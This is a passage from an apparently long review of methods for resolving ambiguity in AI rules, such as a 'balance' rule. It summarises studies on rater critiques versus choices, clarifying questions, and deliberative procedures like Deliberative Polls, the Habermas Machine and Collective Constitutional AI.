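The two models may have interpreted the prompt differently. He et al. found that language models often disagree about what a written rule requires, and "cliché" is a fairly vague word. The model that wrote the stories had even less guidance, since its instructions asked only for an engaging, creative and original story. It wasn't told what the expert intended, and training may have partly revealed this. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the model came to understand the expert's interpretation better or got more practice in applying it, since both would raise the scores.

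The other studies have similar limits. Song and colleagues' puzzles had correct answers that no critique could change. The robot study came closer to testing hidden intention, because each person who taught the robot had a preferred speed that it had not been given. But the robot could already represent speed, so their comments supplied values for existing variables.

A more direct test would keep the rule's wording the same and vary the expert's reading of it. The expert would apply reading A in one run, B in another and C in a third, and would grade only questions like the one about taxes. The researchers would then ask each trained model about the shape of the Earth. If critiques convey the expert's reading, the models trained under A and B should give different answers. A model trained on scores alone would have little basis for choosing between A and B, because an even answer on taxes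 satisfies both.

None of these experiments covers undecided authors or raters who disagree with each other. An undecided author's critique may express a view formed while writing it. When raters disagree, critiques at least make the conflict visible: one asks for "too little about the other side" to be fixed and another "too much about the other side", while a 60/40 split in choices could have several causes. But a developer who trains on both comments without reading them will blend the two interpretations, just as standard reward models do with comparisons.

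### What people say and what they reward

People's words don't always match their choices. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared the two in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues used. In a survey, 1,396 participants rated how important seven qualities were to them, including factuality, creativity and safety. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 chatbots. Up to four chatbots answered the opening prompt in each conversation, so the researchers could estimate which features a person rewarded among answers to the same prompt.

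Length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Answers one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Participants' written comments predicted how much weight they gave length, but the relative importance they assigned to the seven qualities did not. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The pattern remained when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations.

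The match was still far from perfect. If the estimate is extrapolated, a person who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would be roughly indifferent to length, whereas a developer who took the requests literally would expect this person to rate short answers higher. Perhaps such people want brevity but also like the extra information in a longer answer.

The general priorities also carried some information. Participants who considered a quality relatively important tended to give higher ratings to chatbots that other participants saw as strong on it. But they did not reliably reward the text features that the researchers had chosen to represent that quality, such as phrases that introduce another viewpoint. People also tended to see longer answers as covering more viewpoints, so a rater who praises an answer as "balanced" may be responding partly to its length, perhaps without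 realising it.

Personal information barely helped predict participants' choices. A model without it correctly predicted which of two answers a participant would rate higher 65.8% of the time. The two most useful additions, a participant's comments in other conversations and their record of liking particular chatbots, each raised this by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in 770. Survey answers did not detectably help. Using a better general model, still without personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

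These gains are small partly because of limits in the data. Participants typically had only six conversations, and the automatic method for finding requests about length missed roughly four out of five of them. The chatbots also date from late 2023 and gave short answers. Personal information might help more with a longer history and a better reading of the comments.

This evidence suggests that specific comments are more useful than general ones, but it does not support trusting comments over choices in general. A developer can check whether the next answer follows "Don't say which side is right", but "I value balance" is as ambiguous as the rule it is meant to explain. Even specific comments need checking against choices. If a rater writes that answers should not contain verdicts but keeps choosing ones that do, the rater may be swayed by the length of the answers, or may object to verdicts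 only on some topics. Comparing two answers that differ only in the verdict would help distinguish these explanations, especially if the developer repeats the comparison on both taxes and the shape of the Earth.

The PRISM participants were also describing their own tastes, whereas a rule's author has some authority over what the rule means. If the author explains that the balance rule forbids verdicts and then picks an answer that gives one, the explanation should normally outweigh that single choice. If the author keeps picking such answers, they may not have thought through what the rule should require.

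## Does asking clarifying questions resolve ambiguity?

Clarifying questions can settle which reading of a rule is right if the learner notices the ambiguity, asks about it, and gets an answer from someone who has a reading in mind. In experiments, models that ask have often done better than models that guess. But much of this evidence comes from simulated users that were given the correct answer, and results with real people are more mixed.

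In a clarifying dialogue, the model asks questions to find out what somebody wants. Suppose a model asks the person who wrote the balance rule, "Equal space, or space in proportion to the evidence?" The person replies by choosing reading A or B, so the reply carries at most one bit, the same as a comparison. The question carries about 40 bits, at roughly one bit per letter, and from it the person learns exactly which choice the model faces.

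The answer to a direct question that names the readings is easier to interpret than a click. A rater who picks the round-Earth answer may hold reading A and simply consider the shape of the Earth uncontested. The direct question avoids this problem because it doesn't mention the Earth. The author can also reply, "Neither, just don't say which side is right," which adds reading C in a way that a click on one of two answers cannot.

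For a question to help, the model has to complete four steps:

1. Detect that the readings differ. The model could draft an answer under each reading and compare the drafts.
2. Judge whether the difference matters. An even answer on taxes satisfies both A and B, so the model can give it without asking. No answer to the flat-Earth prompt satisfies both.
3. Ask a question whose answer separates the readings.
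4. Carry the answer into its behaviour, including on prompts that nobody mentioned in the dialogue.

### Generative active task elicitation

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with clarifying questions. In its example, someone who enjoys reading about tennis may want news of professional matches or advice on their own serve. The paper's method, generative active task elicitation, has a language model ask about such differences.

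The researchers recruited 388 people and tested how well GPT-4, a leading model at the time, could predict which online articles a person would want to read, when they would consider it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses they thought a website should accept. GPT-4 questioned some participants for up to five minutes, using invented examples, yes-or-no questions or open questions. Others wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted. In the article task, some participants instead labelled examples from an existing collection. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgments from the information they had given.

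Questioning beat written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three tasks, although the difference on the task about stealing bread could be due to chance. On the task about articles, questioning also beat labelling examples. Participants generally found questioning no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and less demanding when they only had to label examples or answer yes or no.

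The success of yes-or-no questions fits the idea that a short answer can be enough when the question is good. But some participants added explanations, so many of their answers contained more than one bit of information.

One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. The participant had probably not thought about universities when writing the description. An author who answers "equal space" may likewise be thinking only of taxes, so a model that asks about a rule in general should also show the author a case where the readings conflict.

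Later methods train models to ask questions instead of only prompting them to. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes STaR-GATE, a 2024 method that fine-tunes a model on questions that make a good response more likely. A 2026 successor, TO-GATE, also covers how the model summarises the replies.

### Questions before a formal specification

*Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether questions help models write specifications that a computer can check. Each of its 189 tasks described a small program in ordinary language. A model had to write the program's precondition (which inputs are allowed) and postcondition (what must be true of the output) in Lean, a proof-checking language. To count as correct, a specification had to compile and pass automatic checks of its meaning.

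In the baseline, a model translated the original description directly. In the other conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first looked for decisions that the description left open and asked a simulated developer about them, with a limit of three or ten questions. It then wrote a fuller description for the translating model. It asked an average of 2.6 questions when limited to three and about 7 when limited to ten.

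| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |

GPT-5.6 had the best result, solving 65.6% of tasks when allowed up to three questions. It solved 24 tasks that it had failed before and failed 12 that it had solved, a net gain of 12 tasks, or 6.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0 to 12.7 points, so the true benefit could be negligible. Sonnet 4.6 did worse with up to three questions and with up to ten, and Sonnet 5 did worse with up to ten, but these losses could also be due to chance.

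Much of the clarified information seems to have been lost in the translation to Lean, particularly in the postconditions. When Sonnet 4.6 wrote the Lean specifications after up to ten clarifying questions, 19 fewer tasks passed the check that the postcondition rules out wrong outputs, and 15 fewer passed the check that it allows every right one. The number of specifications that compiled also fell from 162 to 145, although the share of those that were correct rose slightly, from 70% to 73%. The fuller descriptions may have been more accurate but harder to express in Lean.

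Some of the gains did not come from resolving ambiguity either. One task was to find the longest common prefix of two lists, which has a clear meaning. Claude asked how many conditions the postcondition should have and what each one was, and the simulated developer described all five. The checker could not determine whether parts of the original specification were correct, but it could verify the new one. The original may have been correct, so the questions may only have helped Claude find a form that the checker could handle.

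The simulated developer was another copy of Sonnet 4.6 that had the reference answer and the tests. It could answer only the question it received and could not share Lean code, but it always had a definite answer to consult. The experiment therefore resembles a case of hidden intention with an unusually well-informed author. It does not show what happens when the person answering is forgetful, wrong or undecided.

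### When is a question worth asking?

Every question takes up someone's time, so a model should ask only if the answer is likely to improve what it does. Khebour and Krishnaswamy study this trade-off in shopping dialogues where a customer asks something like "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets. The model earns 1 point for picking the right item, loses 1 point for picking the wrong one, and loses 0.1 points for each question it asks.

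Suppose one question would settle the matter. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, while asking is worth 1 − c, where c is the cost of the question. The model should therefore ask when

p < 1 − c/2

If asking a question reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1, the model should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure of a reading. A model that is 80% sure of reading B should ask, since guessing is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.9. For a rule that will shape millions of answers, asking its author is a tiny burden compared with a mistake, so the threshold is close to 100%. A user who wants a quick reply has more reason to be annoyed by questions.

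Khebour and Krishnaswamy had a language model write a question and an answer at each turn, and trained a small separate component to choose between them. This component came closer to the best number of questions than standard training methods did. The user was a script that always replied truthfully, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to clarifying questions.

A clarifying question can reveal something about a user without helping to decide what to do for them. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline they prefer reveals something about them but cannot affect the choice, whereas asking when they need to arrive might decide it. Some methods select comparisons using measures of information gain, which can miss this distinction.

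CLEAT instead estimates the value of a question by running the same conversation in two ways:

value of asking = average result after asking − average result after carrying on without the question

The version in which the model carries on can still include questions it chooses to ask. The researchers used these estimates to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, and all the users were simulated. On simulated travel tasks, the model scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative method. On another test, where requests lacked necessary information, 48.4% of its final answers were correct, but it resolved every missing point in only 34.9% of cases. A model can therefore reach an acceptable answer without fully clarifying the request, so the answer alone doesn't show that it understood what the user meant.

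*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different test for whether a model needs to ask a question. If the same action is acceptable under every remaining possibility, the model should take it. For example, a group choosing an apartment doesn't need to settle a disagreement about priorities if the same apartment is best either way. If each possibility has an acceptable action but no action is acceptable under all of them, the model should ask. This test separates the tax question from the flat-Earth prompt.

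On 4,320 tasks of this sort, GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it could have just acted, as were 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors. But the instructions may explain many of these mistakes. In a related test with matched pairs of tasks, Astra got both decisions right in 76.7% of pairs under the original instructions and 98.3% when the prompt specified what its response had to contain.

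### Missed ambiguities

In ordinary use, models seem to ask too few clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to classify it, but rarely ask for clarification when answering it. Claude models asked most often. By contrast, models asked questions on almost every trial with incomplete instructions in a pilot for *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), where they built structures from instructions and could ask without penalty. The researchers then had to penalise questions to find out when the models were really uncertain.

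These results are compatible if models ask mainly when a task encourages questions. Developers can change that behavior fairly easily, and there is some evidence that models can also tell when to ask. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), three models asked more often when they were less sure which puzzle piece a person meant.

Noticing the right ambiguity may be harder. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven coding agents on 750 programming problems, each in three versions that omitted the goal, omitted a technical requirement, or replaced a precise word with a vague one. GPT-5-Coder, which did best on missing requirements, asked for 66% of them in its first reply and recovered 95% over a longer conversation with a scripted user. Less efficient agents needed up to 60% more turns to recover the requirements they found. The agents struggled particularly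 with vague words, the closest match to "balanced". Unlike a missing requirement, a vague word leaves no obvious gap, so a model that considers only one meaning can miss the ambiguity.

### Clarifying vague descriptions with people

Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, studied descriptions such as "original" or "well argued", which people may use without starting from a precise meaning. In their first study, 62 people interpreted descriptions of school essays and rated how open to interpretation other descriptions were. Descriptions rated more open also drew more distinct interpretations (rank correlation 0.73).

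Participants also rated the ambiguity of short dialogues after each turn. When the dialogue steadily added detail, the rating fell by an average of 1.94 points on a five-point scale. It rose by 0.73 points when the dialogue raised a new aspect and by 0.52 points when the speaker contradicted an earlier statement. The researchers designed the dialogues to have these effects, so the ratings show that people notice when an answer makes a description more or less ambiguous, but not how often answers do so in practice.

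The second study is better evidence on that point. Thirty-two people spent 15 minutes with a system that asked clarifying questions until a description seemed specific enough, and 15 minutes with an ordinary chatbot that had the same tools. Both systems turned the descriptions into small programs that scored essays. An automatic measure of ambiguity, which had matched people's ratings fairly well in the first study, rose after 46% of the exchanges and fell after 48%. One participant explained "strong reasoning" in more and more detail, asking for peer-reviewed sources and for essays to integrate their findings, and the measured ambiguity rose each time.

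That may partly be a fault in the measure, because a detailed description can be clearer to a person even if there are many ways to compute it. But clarification can raise new questions. If the person who wrote the balance rule replies "in proportion to the evidence, unless the topic is moral", it is then unclear which topics count as moral.

Participants did not rate the questioning system significantly higher than the chatbot for helping them express what they meant. For a similar task, 12 said they would choose the questioning system, 16 would choose the chatbot, and four had no preference. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The chatbot also asked useful questions. Holter and colleagues did not check whether the final programs matched what people wanted. Participants accepted about nine in ten of the programs they saw, but 38% of the programs the researchers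 reran gave zero to more than half the essays.

### Robots that say what they are unsure about

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, robots asked for comparisons that focused on a consideration the person had neglected. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu, the robot instead names the consideration and asks for new demonstrations. If a person carries a coffee cup past a laptop at very different distances each time, they may not care about the distance, or they may not have been paying attention to it. The robot treats the variation as a sign of possible neglect. It says it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and the person demonstrates the task again with that in mind.

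In simulations, asking about features the robot had identified generally worked better than asking about random ones. The researchers then had twelve people teach a real robot arm under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after hearing which feature it was unsure about. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible performance, the learned behaviour improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot.

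The improvement depended on the robot giving the new demonstrations more weight as evidence about the feature it had named and less as evidence about the others. When the researchers weighted everything equally, the improvement became a loss of 0.017. When they applied the unequal weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. So a large part of the benefit came from the robot having information about what the person was thinking about. For the same reason, the answer to a direct question about the balance rule is easier to interpret than a click.

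Naming the feature did not measurably reduce participants' workload. Five preferred it, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. The robot always named the right feature in this study, and participants again knew all four goals in advance, so the demonstrations only had to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

### When people feel understood

Questions can make people less careful about the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then read three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, a recommended lock might take two weeks to install when the participant needed it within one.

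People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations without changes, while the others accepted 39%. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the recommendations took their stated preferences into account. But they accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part they had been asked about and 43% when it was elsewhere, even though both kinds followed their preferences equally well.

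A user's approval after a clarifying dialogue is therefore weak evidence that the model understood. Training on such approval may reward models for asking questions that make people feel understood, whether or not the models use the answers properly. A safer test is to have someone outside the dialogue check the result against the stated interpretation.

### Questions that steer the answer

A question can also influence the answer by limiting the options. The question "Equal space, or space in proportion to the evidence?" leaves out readings C and D, so an author who holds one of those may pick whichever option seems closer. An undecided author may form a preference on the spot and choose the first option. In either case, the model receives a clear answer with no sign of a problem.

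Li, Tamkin and colleagues looked for such an influence and found none. Participants who had talked to GPT-4 later judged the test cases much like those who had written a paragraph. But the researchers compared group averages, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. In the study by Holter and colleagues, some participants did feel steered. One complained that the system could not move past a question about whether stories should leave loose ends, which "wasn't something I was interested in at all". Another said that a question had made them really think about what makes a narrative good. A question can evidently help one person work out what they think, but it may push another towards a distinction they don't care about.

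A developer can reduce this risk by starting with an open question, such as "What should a balanced answer do?", and suggesting possible interpretations only afterwards. The options should include "neither" and "I haven't decided", and different people should see them in different orders. This takes longer than asking for a one-bit answer, but is probably worth the time for a rule that applies to every user.

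### From one answer to a trained model

Even a perfect answer to a clarifying question may apply only to the current task. If a student preparing for a debate tells a chatbot to give each side equal space, the chatbot should do so in that conversation. It should not conclude that its rule on balance requires equal space for every user, because the student was stating a personal need and has no authority over the rule. Training on many such answers would combine different users' wishes, much as a standard reward model combines raters' choices.

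The experiments on clarifying questions did not test whether an answer about one case leads a model to apply a shared rule correctly to others. CLEAT and the method of Khebour and Krishnaswamy train models to ask at better moments, and the answers help with the current task. Allaham and colleagues start over with each program.

To settle what the balance rule means, a developer would have to ask its author or someone else with authority over it. If the answer is B, the developer could rewrite the rule to mention evidence, update the raters' instructions and collect new comparisons on prompts where A and B conflict. The developer could then test the trained model on other prompts of that kind to see whether it follows B. But if two members of the committee that wrote the rule give different answers, the committee still has to decide what the rule should mean.

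## Can deliberation settle what a rule should mean?

Deliberation can help settle what a rule should mean when nobody has decided yet, because people may change what they want as they talk. It doesn't always lead to agreement. Often people come to understand their disagreement better, but somebody still has to decide. Researchers have trained a model on rules that members of the public voted on, but seemingly not yet on rules reached through deliberation.

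*Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive* (Fishkin, 2025), an interview about deliberative democracy, describes people who exchange reasons, consider evidence and stay open to changing their minds. Comparisons, critiques and clarifying questions mostly record what a person already wants, although answering can lead someone to form a view. In deliberation, a change of view is one of the aims. If whoever wrote the balance rule already means reading B (space in proportion to the evidence), asking them directly is enough. Deliberation is more useful when the rule's writer is undecided, or when several people have a say and want different things.

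### How a discussion can end

A company committee that meets to decide what the balance rule should mean might agree on a reading. For example, a member who favoured equal space might switch to reading B after seeing an answer that devotes half its length to the case for a flat Earth. The company could then rewrite the rule.

The members might instead agree only on what the dispute is about, which political scientists call meta-agreement. They might realise that they differ over how far the model's own view of the evidence should shape an answer. Reading C gives that view no role, since the model only reports what people think. Reading A (equal space) lets the model say which side is right but not give that side more room. Under reading B, the evidence determines how much room each side gets.

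Finally, the members might understand each other perfectly and still want different readings. Then they need a vote, or a decision by someone with authority. The discussion has still helped, because they can vote on stated readings of the rule.

A vote on three readings does not always produce a winner, however. Suppose a third of the voters rank the readings A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever reading is chosen, a majority would prefer another, and if the readings are voted on two at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result.

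Meta-agreement prevents this if everyone places the readings in the same order, such as C, A, B, and likes a reading less the further it is from their favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Suppose 40% of voters favour C, 25% favour A and 35% favour B. Those who favour C or B all put A second, so A beats B by 65 to 35 and C by 60 to 40. A wins as a compromise despite having the fewest first choices, but winning doesn't make it a good rule for topics like the shape of the Earth.

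### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used nine Deliberative Polls on 13 issues to test whether deliberation brings preferences closer to being single-peaked. The issues included how Texas utilities should meet demand for electricity and whether towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of the public receives balanced briefing materials, then spends a weekend discussing the issues in moderated small groups and questioning experts. Participants fill in the same survey before and after.

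For each issue, the researchers found the order of the options that fitted the most people's rankings, and recorded the share of people it fitted. This share rose by 0.101 on average. It rose by 0.141 on issues that had received little public attention, but did not rise overall on the three most prominent issues, which included the future of the British monarchy. The largest increase, from 0.515 to 0.803, was for revenue sharing, where the options had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

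After the weekend, agreement about which option was best had risen on only four of the 13 issues and had fallen slightly on average. But enough participants had changed their preferences that, on eight issues, a different option would have beaten every other in a majority vote.

Participants may have just copied the rankings of politicians they liked. List and colleagues found a larger increase among people who knew more about the issue at the end (0.147) than among those who knew less (0.052), which suggests that learning played a part. But well-informed people may differ in other ways too. An experiment in New Haven provides better evidence. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first and half discussed it second, and in each group, most or all of the increase came around the time they discussed it.

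Few people have thought much about what "balanced" should mean for a chatbot, so the balance rule may be an issue where deliberation helps. But the organisers of these polls wrote the options in advance. A committee that started with only readings A, B and C could order them without noticing that reading D, which concerns all of a model's answers together, was missing.

### Separating unsure raters from divided ones

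Deliberation takes time, so a developer will want to use it only where it is likely to help. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) proposes a way to find those cases. Each rater marks a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point on a scale. A wide range means the rater is unsure, while narrow ranges that are far apart mean the raters are sure but disagree.

On a scale from 0 to 1, a rater's uncertainty is the width of their range, and the item's score is the average width. To measure agreement between two raters, Chen and Zhang calculate

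agreement = share of the first rater's range that the second's covers − width of the second's range

They subtract the width because a wide range would overlap with others by chance. They add up each rater's agreement with all the others, average the totals, and reverse the sign to get a disagreement score.

Suppose two raters judge how balanced the half-and-half answer about the flat Earth is. One follows reading A and marks 0.8 to 1, while the other follows reading B and marks 0 to 0.2. Their ranges do not overlap and their uncertainty is 0.2, so agreement is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 and the disagreement score is 0.2. If both raters instead mark 0.2 to 0.8, their ranges overlap fully and their uncertainty is 0.6, so agreement is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the disagreement score is −0.4.

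Chen and Zhang's first measure, which they call "ambiguity", is different from specification ambiguity. A rater may be unsure because a comment is hard to understand out of context, even if the rule is clear. Specification ambiguity is more likely to appear in their disagreement measure, since confident raters who disagree may be reading the rule differently.

When raters are unsure about an item, the developer adds context. When they disagree, two or three people rate the item, discuss it in a text chat and write a guideline to prevent similar disagreements. The developer then adds these guidelines to the instructions for later raters.

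The researchers tested this on 50 word pairs, which people rated for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which they rated for toxicity. Separate groups of 25 raters worked with the original instructions, with added context, or with the new guidelines. The added context was an example sentence for each word in a pair, or the earlier comment that a Wikipedia comment replied to.

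| Change from the original instructions | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty on the most uncertain tenth of items, with context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement on the most disputed tenth, with guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |

Each tenth contains only five items. Items chosen for extreme scores also tend to get less extreme scores when new people rate them, so part of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. This effect is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the other remedy did not significantly reduce the same items' scores.

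The remedies sometimes had side effects. The new guidelines made raters less sure about the most disputed word pairs, perhaps because they now considered more kinds of similarity. When everyone received context for every item, average disagreement rose by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments, but neither increase was significant by the researchers' standard. Using the guidelines on every item had no significant effect on either measure.

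Chen and Zhang then used their existing ratings to simulate giving context to the most uncertain tenth of items, guidelines to the most disputed tenth, and nothing to the rest. Average uncertainty and disagreement fell on both tasks, with the largest drops in disagreement about word pairs (8.7%) and uncertainty about comments (6.4%). But these reductions were not statistically significant, partly because at least four fifths of the items stayed the same. Matching the remedy to the problem is sensible, but it still needs a larger test.

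The guidelines had limits. One covered few cases because it exempted only statements about policies from being rated toxic. Another described condescending statements as likely to be toxic but left raters to decide which statements were condescending. Similarly, a group that discussed only the flat-Earth prompt might write a guideline about settled science that doesn't help raters judge a claim that four fifths of experts accept.

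### Joint statements drafted by AI

Groups can also deliberate through an AI mediator. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested one, called the Habermas Machine, with more than 5,000 people in the UK. Participants, typically in groups of five, each privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show. The participants ranked those drafts, criticised the winner in writing, and ranked the revised versions.

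Rankings are low-bandwidth feedback, but the people in this procedure rank statements of a position rather than answers that follow from it. A committee could likewise rank "give each side equal space" against "give space in proportion to the evidence", and its choice would directly identify a reading of the rule. The members' written opinions and critiques would help supply the statements to rank.

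Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. The human mediators were fellow participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so professionals might have done better. Groups also ranked revisions that took account of their critiques above revisions by a version of the machine that had not seen the critiques.

The researchers measured agreement on the issue itself by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. This gap grew by about eight percentage points, as much as if one person had changed sides in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in other groups, where people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator.

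These results do not show that the groups settled what anything meant. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Participants also did not have to apply the statements to new cases.

### Public votes on a model's rules

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained a model on public input. They asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants could propose rules and vote on other people's, and they cast 38,252 votes. The researchers sorted the voters into two groups by similarity of opinion, then scored each rule by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A rule supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723.

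One of the resulting principles, a version of the balance rule, favoured the response with the most "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". The researchers wrote it by merging three proposals, including one that asked for "both sides of the political spectrum", which is a different requirement from presenting all sides. The principle doesn't specify how much space each side should get. Another principle favoured the response most grounded in facts, and Huang and colleagues left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict.

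They then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one using the public's list and the other using the list Anthropic published in 2023. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about equally well on general knowledge and maths. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists consider the landing real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model declined more often to give opinions on political survey questions.

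So the public's model acted roughly as reading B requires on a factual question and as reading C requires on political ones. The participants had not voted on this way of applying the rule, though it may well be a good one. The moon answer is also only one example, and its prompt came from a set that the researchers wrote to bring out differences. They had no direct measure of whether a model followed its principles, and according to *C3AI* (2025), researchers had still not investigated whether models follow individual principles.

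Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the participants voted on the rules without discussing them, and that people may agree on a principle but not on how to apply it. They suggest letting participants deliberate and showing them examples of a model's behaviour.

Developers of commercial models have explored methods for using public input but have not meaningfully adopted them so far, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). The survey reports that OpenAI funded several experiments, which ran into shifting opinions, unrepresentative participants and polarised topics.

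### Reasons or pressure?

People may agree because they find the reasons convincing, or because they don't want to be the odd one out. In the Habermas Machine experiments, opinion shifted towards the majority more often (in 29% to 32% of discussions) than towards the minority (20% to 26%).

Pressure to conform does not seem to explain most of this. Participants wrote in private, and reading others' opinions alone did not make groups agree more. People also did not move further towards the majority when more of the statements they saw favoured its view. In the Deliberative Polls, people met face to face for a whole weekend and agreed slightly less on their first choices afterwards, which is not what strong pressure would produce. However, those polls had trained moderators who tried to stop anyone from dominating, and a company meeting may not have them.

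AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf can gain influence without better arguments. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people and divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. An agent moved the result closer to its person's wishes if that person told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative, or if it spoke later. Telling an agent to argue more logically made no significant difference.

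### Who takes part

A group of volunteers may not resemble the people a rule affects. Tessler and colleagues repeated their procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population and found a similar increase in agreement. Huang and colleagues matched their sample to American adults by age, gender, income and region, but excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Neither sample represents a chatbot's users worldwide. Representativeness matters most if the group has authority over the rule, and much less if a company is only clarifying its own intentions.

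A representative group can still outvote a minority, an objection that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises about the public's list of principles. The scoring gives minorities some protection because a rule needs support in both opinion groups. But a rule that 5% of each group strongly oppose can still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and pass easily.

Evidence on how AI mediators treat minority views is mixed. In the Habermas Machine experiments, minorities made up 29% of the groups on average. The first statements gave their views a proportionate weight of 0.29, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. By contrast, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which AI summaries systematically underrepresented minority views. The difference may be due to the chance Habermas Machine participants had to criticise a draft. A mediator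 could also fail individuals. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that its reward model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English.

### Vague agreement

A group can agree quickly if its statement is vague enough. Before switching to budgets, Anthis and colleagues had agents write policies in ordinary language on how to govern large groups of AI agents. The simulated people whom the policy-writing agents represented were so easily satisfied that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. Real people may be harder to please, and Dong and colleagues found that ambiguous statements did not win over opponents. But people who vaguely support a rule may not notice that they interpret it differently from one another.

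The budget exposed disagreements because more money for one priority meant less for another. Difficult cases can also expose disagreements about what a written rule means, as the flat-Earth prompt does for readings A and B. A committee could also give its final wording to people who missed the discussion and check whether they apply it consistently, much as Chen and Zhang did with their guidelines.

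### What it costs

Small discussions are cheap. Chen and Zhang paid 40 people at least $20 each and got 11 guidelines for about $73 apiece before bonuses. Larger processes can be very slow. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes a 20-year public consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys in the US. A group using the Habermas Machine needs about 15 minutes per question. Having groups of five discuss each of the 70,000 requests on which Zhang and colleagues found that models diverged would still take about 87,500 hours of people's time, so a developer has to choose a few cases that represent many others.

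AI agents could reduce the effort by deliberating for people, as they do on *Habermolt* (2026), a public website. In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 746 people each tried three methods: having an agent represent them, joining a discussion with AI agents, and telling a single AI model what they wanted. Most preferred to take part in the discussion themselves. Being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But people changed their own views less when an agent spoke for them, which would defeat much of the purpose of deliberation for an undecided committee.

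### From a deliberated rule to a trained model

Only Huang and colleagues tested how the public's rules affected a trained model, and their participants did not deliberate.

| Study | Did people exchange reasons? | What did they produce? | Who or what then applied it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and colleagues | Yes, in person | Rankings of policies | Nobody |
| Chen and Zhang | Yes, by text | Guidelines | New human raters |
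| Tessler and colleagues | Through an AI mediator | Group statements | Nobody |
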